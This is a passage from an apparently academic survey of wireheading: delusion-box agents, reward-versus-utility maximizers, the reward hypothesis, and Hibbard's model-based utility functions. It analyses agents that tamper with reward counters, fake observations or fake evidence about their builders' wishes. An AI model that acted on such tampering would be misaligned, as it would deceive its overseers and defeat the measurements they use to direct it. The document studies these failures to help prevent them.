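The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. The robot would still see the workshop clearly and know that the tray was empty, but this would not affect its score.

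Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward a judge issues from the reward the agent receives. For example, a chess judge watches the board and issues an "inner reward" of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The agent receives only an "observed reward", which is the inner reward after any tampering. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1 and then loses, the judge issues −1 but the agent receives 1. The agent chooses its actions based on the observed reward, not the inner reward, so the loss doesn't count against it.

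### When the box pays

An agent that isn't sure the box exists takes a risk by relying on it. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the reward it expects per step without using the box.

An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P.

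If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − P(1 − r̄).

The agent is certain to use the box once the first figure exceeds the second:

P > 1 − P(1 − r̄)

P(2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ = 0.5 and P = 0.6, using the box is worth at least 0.6 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.7, so these bounds don't determine whether the agent uses it. If P rises to 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and leaving it alone at most 0.65, so the agent uses it. The bounds are equal at P ≈ 0.67, and above that the agent uses the box.

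| Expected reward without the box (r̄) | Ring and Orseau's threshold, 1/(2 − r̄) | Switching point if honest work pays r̄ with or without a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The threshold rises with r̄ because an agent that already earns a good reward has more to lose by trying to use a box that may not exist. Rewarding the robot well for honest work therefore delays its use of the box but doesn't prevent it, because the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is below 1, and a sufficiently confident agent will cross it.

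The 50% threshold for an agent that receives no reward is only an upper bound on how sure it must be before it switches to the box. It covers the case least favorable to the box, in which honest work would have yielded the full reward of 1 if there had been no box. The last column of the table instead assumes that honest work yields r̄ whether or not the box exists and that a failed attempt to use the box yields 0. The agent then switches as soon as P exceeds r̄, which is never above Ring and Orseau's threshold. In their own setup, it might switch even earlier. Every action includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action, so the robot could run the press and program the box at the same time. If the program did nothing when there was no box, the attempt would not reduce the robot's reward, and the robot would make it at any probability above zero.

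Once the box delivers 1 at every step, all the agent's ordinary actions in the workshop have the same value. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties alphabetically, so the robot would then perform whichever action came first in its list.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simpler version of the result, without the uncertainty. They assume that in every situation the agent can get an expected reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that no action directed at the task has an expected reward above some limit below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, manipulating the measurement forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the limit for honest work is 0.5, working honestly for one step and manipulating from then on is worth at most 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The agent therefore loses at least half a point by working honestly first. This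 minimum loss is the same at any discount factor, because manipulation remains available at the next step and the future is equally good either way.

The proof depends heavily on the manipulation always being available. If the builders would disconnect a robot they caught tampering with the counter, the robot might lose many steps of reward for one step of tampering, and the lemma wouldn't apply.

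Hutter guessed that AIXI would leave its reward system alone to avoid an early death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the risk of death outweighs a higher reward. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A dangerous action gives 2, but has a 50% chance each time of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so a reward maximizer chooses the safe action.

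The delusion box doesn't carry this danger, because the agents in that model can't die. Ring and Orseau also considered a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argued that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward maximizer would keep using the box and otherwise act exactly like an agent whose only aim was to preserve its code. Hutter's worry about death is therefore a reason for a reward maximizer to tamper safely, and to refrain only if it can't.

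In all these models the agent wants reward by definition. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) instead considers an agent that has to work out what its rewards are meant to indicate. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and no observation can refute this. As long as the counter works properly, "make diamonds" and "make the counter send points" fit the robot's experience equally well.

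### Three agents without a reward signal

Ring and Orseau define three more agents by changing only the utility function and the horizon function.

| Agent | Score u(h) | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | The present step and the next m, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All later steps, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
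| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | The present step and the next m, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so higher for histories it thought unlikely | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent can meet its goal only once, and success is worth more the sooner it comes. The agent judges success by its observations alone. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a full tray of diamonds, that honest work would take ten steps, and that a faked sequence of three observations would satisfy the goal. If P is the probability the robot assigns to the box existing, faking is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and working at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, which is less than 1%. This threshold is much lower than the reward maximizer's because every step of delay halves the value of success. If faking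 took as long as working, the threshold would be 1 and the box would offer no advantage.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation. If it observes a complicated world directly, it will keep making mistakes, but it can program the delusion box to show only zeros and then predict zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover this option before it understands the world. Each mistaken prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, so a hypothesis that starts out more probable takes fewer mistakes to reach. If the true world had an initial probability of 1/1,024, finding it takes about ten mistakes. The broader hypothesis that the world contains *some* delusion box must be more probable than that, say 1/8, and reaching it takes about three. The agent can then use the box to replace its real observations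 and stop making mistakes.

Both of these agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see their environment. The reward maximizer avoids this because it only has to overwrite the reward number attached to its observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent, the opposite of the prediction-seeker, tries to reach a history that its beliefs made improbable, because such a history rules out many hypotheses about the world. A row of zeros from its own box doesn't help, because the agent wrote the program and already knows the output. If it instead watches an unfamiliar machine that could do either of two equally likely things at each step, the probability of its history halves every time, falling to 1/1,024 after ten steps. The box cuts the agent off from the inner environment, where the surprises are, so the agent has reason to avoid it. Ring and Orseau say only that it won't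 use the box *consistently*, and they argue this for an agent that already knows how the world works. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

This resistance to the box has a weakness. Each toss of a fair coin also halves the probability of the history, without limit, but teaches the agent nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts this kind of agent in a world with randomness. A later design instead maximizes the information the agent expects to gain about which world it is in, and coin tosses provide no such information. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the agent's reason for avoiding the box depends on the box being unable to produce random observations. If the box could produce them, the agent might use it to keep generating noise to observe.

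Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for building general AI. That seems to solve the wrong problem, since an agent built to seek surprising observations is of little use to someone who wants diamonds. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility function is very specialized, while designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for the many different goals they might give a machine.

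The comparison shows that the trouble comes from scoring observations the agent can supply to itself, and reward is only the easiest of these to fake. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no reward signal, yet they also use the box. All three agents that use it judge success by observations they can write for themselves. The knowledge-seeker also scores its observations, but it can't score well by dictating them. Hibbard's remedy was to score a learned model of the world instead of observations.

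Whether all of this counts as wireheading depends partly on how the word is defined. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers a reward maximizer's use of the box precisely analogous to the rat's pressing of a bar, since each action raises the agent's own reward. The analogy is looser for an agent without a reward signal, but he thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea to such agents.

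### What the arguments leave open

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" more often than as theorems with proofs. Hibbard, who restates them in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments for the three agents that use the box look formal but fall short of complete proofs. He also notes that they don't rely on AIXI's particular way of forming beliefs. The argument about the reward maximizer is the most secure, since it needs only a few lines of arithmetic and Africa and Ting have since proved a closely related result. The argument about the prediction-seeker is much looser, since it compares how quickly the agent would reach two beliefs without showing in detail how the agent would act before reaching them.

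Wyeth and Hutter remark that the general definition hints at a wide class of utility functions without developing them rigorously, and they show that some utility functions have no best policy. For example, an agent might be able to press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no penalty for waiting. Pressing one step later always earns more (0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100), but waiting forever earns nothing, so the first of the three lines has no highest value to pick. The problem doesn't arise for a reward maximizer that looks only m steps ahead, because it has a finite number of plans to compare.

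Like AIXI, these agents can't run on any computer. Ring and Orseau chose them because only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy in every computable world, and they wanted to know the limits that computable agents approach. Their result therefore describes the best strategy, which a real program with the same utility function might not find. It might never discover the box, or might find a worse way of cheating first.

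The model also keeps most of the traditional separation between agent and world. The agent can alter its inputs, but the world can't alter its decision procedure, except where Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start from AIXI and remove this separation in stages, looking for new opportunities to wirehead at each stage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI can't handle a world containing another AIXI because it considers only worlds that a computer program could approximate from below, and a world containing an AIXI isn't one of them.

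In a footnote, Ring and Orseau make the assumption that matters most for a real machine, which is that the agent has already explored its world and become as confident as it needs to be that the box exists. Hibbard adds that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as one likes. But a reward maximizer explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and Hutter listed as an open question whether AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity. The agent's starting beliefs matter too. AIXI's depend on the lengths of programs, which vary with the programming language, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some choices of language make those beliefs "dogmatic". If the robot began with a strong enough conviction that touching the counter would end in disaster, it might never touch it and so never find out that it was wrong.

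## Whether reward maximizers and utility maximizers differ

In Ring and Orseau's framework, a reward maximizer is a utility maximizer whose utility function returns the latest reward. In *Learning what to value*, Daniel Dewey argued that this function would be a bad choice for a very intelligent machine because the machine's goals would often conflict with people's. He also described agents that builders could make instead.

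### The final goal of a reward learner

Dewey argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. On that view, a reward learner has this final goal before it has learned anything. It learns only instrumental goals from its environment, such as winning at chess if the environment rewards checkmates, or making diamonds if it rewards diamonds.

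Suppose the builders move the diamond robot to a workshop where the counter awards points for sapphires instead of diamonds. If the robot is a reward maximizer, it will keep making diamonds until it learns what the new counter rewards, and then it will stop. On Dewey's account, its goal was always to earn points, though someone who took diamonds to be its goal would conclude that the goal had changed.

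The builders want diamonds, so a reward maximizer serves them only while making diamonds yields the most reward. They can try to keep it that way, for instance by guarding the counter. But they would have to block every option that yields more reward, including options that only a very intelligent machine would think of.

### Three decision rules

Dewey's agents plan over complete histories. As before, h is the history so far and a is an action the agent could take now. H is a complete history that starts with h and a and runs to the end of the agent's life. P(H | ha) is the probability the agent gives to H if it takes action a. Every agent takes the action with the highest score, but each calculates the score differently:

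1. Reward maximizer: Σ(H) P(H | ha) × (total of the rewards still to come in H)
2. Observation-utility maximizer: Σ(H) P(H | ha) × U(H)
3. Value learner: Σ(H) P(H | ha) × Σ(U) P(U | H) × U(H)

The designers of an observation-utility maximizer write its utility function U before they switch the agent on. U can use only the history of the agent's actions and observations.

A value learner doesn't know which utility function is right. It has a pool of candidates, and P(U | H) is the probability that candidate U is right given the history H. The designers supply these probabilities instead of a utility function, so they need to know what would count as evidence about their wishes, but not how to write those wishes down.

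A value learner that is certain of one utility function chooses exactly as an observation-utility maximizer with that function would. An observation-utility maximizer whose utility function adds up the rewards chooses exactly as a reward maximizer would. Every reward maximizer is therefore also a utility maximizer, and the only possible dispute is whether every utility maximizer is also a reward maximizer.

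Dewey's agents act for a finite number of steps, which keeps the mathematics simple. Wyeth and Hutter later extended AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and proved that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. Continuity roughly means that events affect the score less and less the further in the future they are. This condition excludes their example of a button that gives a higher score the longer the agent waits to press it.

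### What the diamond robot would choose

Suppose the robot has one shift left and three options. It can make 10 diamonds and receive 10 points. It can seize the counter and receive 1,000 points but make no diamonds. Or it can rewrite its own scoring rule so that every history scores 1,000,000. It will then have no reason to do anything and will end the shift with no diamonds and no points.

| Agent | Make diamonds | Seize the counter | Rewrite the rule | Choice |
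|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | Seize the counter |
| Observation-utility maximizer that counts diamonds | 10 | 0 | 0 | Make diamonds |
| Value learner, 99.5% sure that diamonds are what counts and 0.5% that points are | 10 | 5 | 0 | Make diamonds |

The rewrite scores 0 in every row because each agent judges it by the rule it has now, like the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues. The agent that counts diamonds predicts that the rewrite would lead to a shift without diamonds. The reward maximizer predicts that after the rewrite it would leave the counter alone and receive no points, so it also scores the rewrite 0. The two agents differ only in how they score tampering with the counter.

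Their "hedonistic" agent would take the million. Dewey's reward maximizer isn't hedonistic in this sense, because it adds up the rewards in the history it predicts, regardless of how it will value them later.

The value learner's choice is less secure than it looks in the table. It is only 0.5% sure that points are what counts, so its score for seizing the counter is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. If it were more than 1% sure, it would seize the counter. At 10%, the score would be 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the robot would seize the counter despite being 90% sure that its builders wanted diamonds.

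The designers could avoid this by putting both candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 10 diamonds and 1,000 points each score 1. With probabilities of 90% for the diamond candidate and 10% for the point candidate, making diamonds then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, while seizing the counter scores 0.1. But the value-learner rule doesn't set the scale, so designers who leave the utility function open still have to decide how much a diamond under one candidate is worth relative to a point under another.

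They also have to get the evidence right. Suppose a value learner knows that its builders want diamonds of one cut, and thinks square and round equally likely. In one shift it can make 10 square diamonds or 5 round ones. If it makes square ones without asking, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 diamonds of the right cut. If it can ask the foreman first without losing any time, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so it asks. The design is attractive because it gives the learner its own reason to find out what people want.

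Now suppose the designers' rule for evidence treats any voice at the microphone as the foreman's. The robot can play itself a recording of the word "square", become certain, and score the shift at 10. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a later post on Dewey's design, an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a utility function as long as its probabilities over utility functions are well behaved, which here means that the robot's possible later probabilities must average to its present one. Asking the foreman meets this condition, because the probability of "square" goes to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, averaging 0.5. Playing the recording violates it, because the probability goes to 1 every time. The post adds that an agent that starts with one utility function and updates it by fixed rules can still end up doing something very like wireheading.

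Everitt and Hutter later designed an agent that uses its reward as evidence about the utility function, and they restricted its actions to remove the incentive to fake that evidence. They defined the restriction in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't need to list the forbidden actions.

### The objections of April 2011

A draft of Dewey's paper circulated some months before the conference. On 25 April 2011 Tim Tyler, who had written his own analysis of wireheading, recommended the draft to an online discussion group. Curt Welch replied later that day, saying that Dewey had missed something obvious.

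Welch agreed that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer would seize its reward. But anyone who builds an observation-utility maximizer has to give it hardware that calculates the expected value. One can see the resulting agent as two machines, one that calculates a number and one that picks actions to make that number high. The calculator is a physical object, so a clever enough agent will realize that it could tamper with the calculator. Welch thought it made no difference whether people called the calculator part of the agent or part of the environment.

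Dewey answered that an observation-utility maximizer tries to bring about a future that scores well under its current utility function, not one in which it assigns a high number. He asked how altering the function would help with that.

Dewey was right about the agent he had defined. Its calculator compares the options now available, including tampering with the calculator. For the diamond robot, that option is the rewrite, which scores 0. In Welch's pair of machines, the part that picks actions instead looks for whatever will make the calculator's *later* output high.

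But Welch had that design in mind because he expected practical AI to act on learned habits instead of planning ahead. His example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that estimates the chance of winning from the position on the board. As Welch describes it, the learning procedure moves the program's estimates for the positions in a game toward 1 after a win and toward 0 after a loss. A robot could learn in the same way from a diamond-counting circuit inside its own body. If it accidentally short-circuited the counter and the reading jumped, the learning procedure would strengthen whatever the robot had just done. The robot would never use the old function to compare a future full of diamonds with a future full of short circuits.

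So Welch's objection fails against a planner that judges futures by its present function, but it works against a learner that has a built-in scoring device and doesn't plan this way. Building the device into the machine therefore isn't enough to escape the objection. Welch thought that builders could find workarounds, such as tying the device so closely to everything else that the machine would wreck itself before it could collect the reward. But he couldn't think of a way to build an intelligent machine for which the problem would never arise.

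By the end of April, Bill Hibbard had stated a related objection algebraically. He set the reward to 0 at every step except the last, and defined the last reward as the expected utility of the history. The total reward then equals the expected utility, so the reward maximizer and the observation-utility maximizer always choose the same action. Hibbard asked whether both would then show the bad behavior that Dewey attributed to reward maximizers. Welch made much the same objection without the algebra, writing that Dewey had only renamed the function the designer has to specify.

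Dewey replied that rewards are part of the agent's observations and come from its environment, so an agent whose rewards are defined as equal to a formula is not a reward maximizer.

Hibbard's equation is correct, but his worry doesn't follow from it. Under his definition, a robot that seizes the counter gets a "reward" of 0, because the history contains no diamonds and the definition doesn't depend on the counter. The robot therefore makes diamonds. It behaves just as the observation-utility maximizer does, so it lacks the flaw Dewey warned about. The builders might instead put the formula in a box on the wall that monitors the workshop and sends the robot a number. That robot is a reward maximizer in Dewey's sense, and it will behave like the first robot only until it gains control of the box.

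Tyler thought the two kinds of agent differed somewhat, and on 28 April he gave an example. A machine can sense A, B or C and respond with D, E or F. So far it has sensed A and done D for a reward of 1, sensed B and done E for 3, sensed A and done E for 3, and sensed B and done D for 1. It now senses A again. A utility maximizer could choose D, depending on its utility function, but a reward maximizer would most likely choose E, which has brought a higher reward than D.

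Welch answered that a designer who wanted D wouldn't have assigned so much reward to E. The designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the machine did what a utility maximizer would have done and 0 otherwise, and a good enough learner would come to behave the same way as the utility maximizer. Tyler agreed the next day. If designers can program a reward learner's brain and reward function and give it false memories from before it was switched on, they can make it produce any finite sequence of actions in response to any specified finite input. Since Dewey's draft proved that any agent can take the form of an observation-utility maximizer, Tyler concluded that neither kind of agent had a characteristic way of behaving.

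That is true in principle, but it would take an enormous amount of training. With only three possible inputs at each step, ten steps give 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 59,049 = 88,572 situations, and the designer needs a false memory for each of them. A robot with a camera has far more than three possible inputs at each step.

Even if the two agents behaved identically, they would do so for different reasons. Suppose the builders give the reward-maximizing robot false memories in which touching the counter always gave 0 points. It will leave the counter alone, just as the diamond-counting agent does. But if it finds out that the memories are false, it will touch the counter to get the 1,000 points. The diamond-counting agent can know from the start that touching the counter would give it 1,000 points and still have no reason to touch it.

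Tyler had a better objection, that a utility maximizer might fake its utility. He asked how anyone would tell a machine to maximize temperature, for example, and not its perception of temperature. Dewey's utility function U depends only on actions and observations. If U counts the diamonds in the camera image, the robot can hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box.

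Everitt and colleagues point out that U has one defense that a reward signal lacks. It also takes the agent's actions as input, so it can assign 0 to any history in which the robot held up a photograph. But the designers would need to recognize every such trick from a record of actions and observations, and a clever robot would know more tricks than they do. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post that proposes replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function, concedes that the phrase "we can just define" hides the really hard questions.

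### Whether every goal can be written as reward

Hibbard turned one utility function into a reward by definition. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is much broader, because it covers every goal and purpose. If he is right, using reward does not limit the goals a designer can give a machine.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the claim by imagining a person who can convey a task to a learner only through reward. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of situations and actions. It proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is walking around a grid always in the same direction, when any of the four directions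 will do.

Their simplest example has two situations and two actions, and it fits the diamond robot well. Suppose the robot goes back and forth between two benches, and its builders want it to use a different hand at each so that its arms wear evenly. At the first bench, it gets a reward of w for using its left hand and x for using its right. At the second, it gets y for the left and z for the right.

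| Habit | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | w + z | Yes |
| Right, then left | x + y | Yes |
| Left, then left | w + y | No |
| Right, then right | x + z | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable habits add up to w + x + y + z, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, the acceptable habits can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the builders choose. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the second bench's rewards by the same factor in every row.

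Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in batches of 200 for small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Reward could express all 200 sets in almost none of the batches. They also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. However, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. Builders who don't know which workshop their robot will be used in may therefore be unable to write its reward.

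The limit arises because the robot's description of its situation leaves out the past. If the description included the hand the robot last used, a reward of 1 for every change of hands would express the task perfectly. AIXI's definition allows the environment to give rewards that depend on the whole history, so this result doesn't show that some tasks can't be given to AIXI.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They take a goal to be a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and begin with the four axioms of the expected utility theorem:

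- Completeness: the preferences compare any two prospects, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: they never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

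Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function over histories, which is easy to turn into a reward. The reward at each step is the change in utility that the step caused. If the utility of the history so far runs 0, 4, 4, 3, 10, the rewards are 4, 0, −1 and 7, which add up to 10. The total always equals the final utility minus the initial one.

So the hypothesis is true under these axioms, but not very informative. The device that produces the reward may need a record of everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent and a limited observer may both be unable to calculate the reward.

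A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The preference between them may become weaker, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

This is discounting, with a discount that can vary from step to step. The task with two hands violates the axiom. After using its left hand, the robot should prefer to use its right, and after using its right, it should prefer its left. Whatever the robot would prefer at the second bench alone, at least one of these first steps has to reverse that preference, or create one if the robot was indifferent. Multiplying by a discount between 0 and 1 can do neither. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

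Even a reward with perfect memory can't express a goal that violates one of the original four axioms. In a version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, the robot's builders want as many diamonds as possible, provided that the press breaks at most once per shift on average. Running the press gently gives 6 diamonds and one breakage, and running it fast gives 10 diamonds and two breakages. The builders prefer to run it gently, because running it fast violates their condition.

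If a coin flip now decides each morning whether the robot works, gentle running averages 3 diamonds and half a breakage, while fast running averages 5 diamonds and one breakage. Both meet the condition, so the builders prefer fast running. Adding the same chance of an idle day to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

One can take this as a counterexample to the hypothesis or deny that such a condition belongs in a rational goal. Bowling and colleagues leave the choice open in a way, since they specify what the hypothesis requires without declaring it true or false. But the builders' condition seems sensible for anyone who has to order spare parts, so it would be odd to say that the builders have no goal.

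*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can express only goals whose parts can be compared and share a common measure. No reward function can represent the preferences of someone who can't rank justice against mercy and doesn't regard them as equally good. Designers can get around some of these limits by using a reward with several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that Markov rewards with enough dimensions can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For the two benches, two scores are enough, one for each hand, if the robot must earn at least one point on both in every round.

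*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects on biological grounds. It grants that having many drives doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and the rest into one number. But it argues that independence fails because the body's variables have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep each of them within bounds instead of maximizing anything. Lethal limits alone don't seem to show that independence fails. If a limit applies to what actually happens, an ordinary utility function can express it by giving 0 to every history in which the animal overheats. Independence fails when the limit applies to an average or a risk, as it does for the builders and their press.

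*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the most recent overview, compares a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Small changes to a reward function can unintentionally change the preferences it expresses. A marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time, with no penalty for slowing down, earns the most reward by endlessly slowing down and speeding up again. If she adds a matching penalty for slowing down, the extra reward no longer changes which training plan is best. Abel and Ho list several ways of writing goals that can express more than Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and formulas about the order of events.

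On this view, designers use reward to express goals, and the theorems are about which goals they can express this way. The theorems assume that the agent receives the number the formula gives. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that an agent could compute from its own observations from rewards that a designer computes and sends, but in both cases the reward is a function of a history. The assumption can fail for the diamond robot, which gets its number from a counter. "One point per diamond" expresses what its builders want about as well as any formula could, but for a shift in which the robot seizes the counter, the formula gives 0 and the robot still receives 1,000.

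## Goals about the world instead of the reward input

"One point per diamond" is a rule about diamonds, but everything the robot knows about the tray comes from the camera images and numbers it receives. If that meant a learning agent could only want certain inputs, then every learner would have some version of the aim of controlling its reward.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility over sequences of perceptions and concedes that this may be its most questionable philosophical step. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. People learn about their families only through their senses, but this doesn't seem to force them to care about the sensory inputs, so perhaps one could build a machine that uses its inputs for information without caring about them.

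### Scoring a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (written in 2011, published in 2012), Hibbard tried to define goals about the world instead of the reward input. He starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He judges that they are reasonably happy based on that belief, not on anything he is looking at. If he watches a movie, he sees and hears other things, but he knows it is make-believe and doesn't change his mind about the dogs.

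His agent calculates utility in two steps, where h is again the history of actions and observations:

1. Find the model q with the highest P(h | q) × (initial weight of q).
2. u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

In the first step, P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the agent's observations, given its actions. A model in which each run of the press succeeds with probability 0.8 assigns probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 to a success, then a failure, then a success. Shorter models start with more weight, as in AIXI.

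In the second step, z is a possible history of the model's internal states, such as what was in the tray at each moment, whether or not the camera was pointing at it. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the tray holding a diamond, and the agent scores a diamond as 1 and an empty tray as 0, the utility is 0.9.

The result still depends only on the agent's history, so Hibbard's agent is formally one of Dewey's observation-utility maximizers. But an image of a diamond now counts only as evidence about the tray. The agent's actions are also part of that evidence, so the model can account for a photograph that the agent has just put in front of the lens.

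### Why the agent gains nothing by fooling itself

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has one hidden variable that matters, which can be pictured as a lamp. Every four steps, the lamp is randomly set to red or green. At each step the agent guesses the next color, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can also put a red or green slide in front of its camera, and this slide is a small delusion box.

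The agent starts with a temporary utility function that only makes it explore and learn. Soon after the lamp changes color, the agent inserts the slide for a step or two and then removes it. The lamp always has the same color as before the slide went in. Something other than the camera image must have stored that color in the meantime, so the agent's model has to include a lamp as well as an image. The agent then switches to its permanent utility function, which scores guesses against the lamp.

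If the agent watches the lamp, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the slide in place, it can't tell what color the lamp is and averages 0.5. Under a rule that scored guesses against the camera image, the agent would choose to leave the slide in place, because it could pick the slide to match its guess.

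| What the guess has to match | Watch the lamp | Leave the slide in place |
|---|---|---|
| The color in the camera image | 0.875 | 1 |
| The color of the lamp in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent avoids the slide only because it needs information. One look after each change of color is enough, so on the other three steps it would lose nothing by looking at the slide. Hibbard concedes more generally that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing. In his other example, the environment follows a regular cycle except for a 1% chance of a deviation at each step, and the agent keeps watching only because a deviation is possible.

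So a model-based agent might sometimes be indifferent to delusion, which is very different from wanting it. A diamond robot of this kind might watch movies while it waited for the press, but it wouldn't leave the tray empty to watch them. Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this by example, not proved it for a broad class of agents.

### Finding the diamonds in the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't point to the part of the model that represents diamonds. Instead, they write a description and rely on the agent to find what matches it. In the lamp example, the description is "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard also imagines a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designers might describe Smith by his name, address and photograph.

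How well this works depends on how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as with chess, they can write the model themselves. They know a good deal about the physical world, and Hibbard thinks they can describe the people and things in it well enough. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that using reward doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the environment will give the agent accurate information about what it should do. That seems right, even though reward can look like the option that assumes the least.

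The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. In a 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard plays down errors in the model, arguing that they would cause much simpler disasters first. He writes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. But the robot's model could predict everything correctly and still contain both a stone in the tray and a diamond-shaped patch in the camera image. Both fit a photograph of a diamond, so better predictions wouldn't show the robot which one its builders meant.

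The agent's goal is fixed in the sense that its description stays as the designers wrote it. Hibbard's theorem that an agent won't rewrite its utility function supports this. But he expects agents in the real world to keep learning, and says that what the description refers to may change as the model changes. The robot could keep the word "diamond" but come to apply it to something else.

### When the scored state includes the delusion

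Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that a goal about the world can still lead an agent to deceive itself. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, which includes things like the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its own reward sensor.

They first confirm a simple version of Hibbard's conclusion. If the utility function u depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is:

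V(a) = Σ(inner states) P(inner state | a) × u(inner state)

The formula no longer includes the delusion, so an action that changes only the sensor can't raise the value. They also prove an approximate version of this result. If jamming the counter never changes the robot's score by more than 0.1, and each diamond is worth 0.1, the robot will give up at most one diamond to jam it.

Their counterexample is a utility function that scores the whole state:

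u(state) = d(u′(state))

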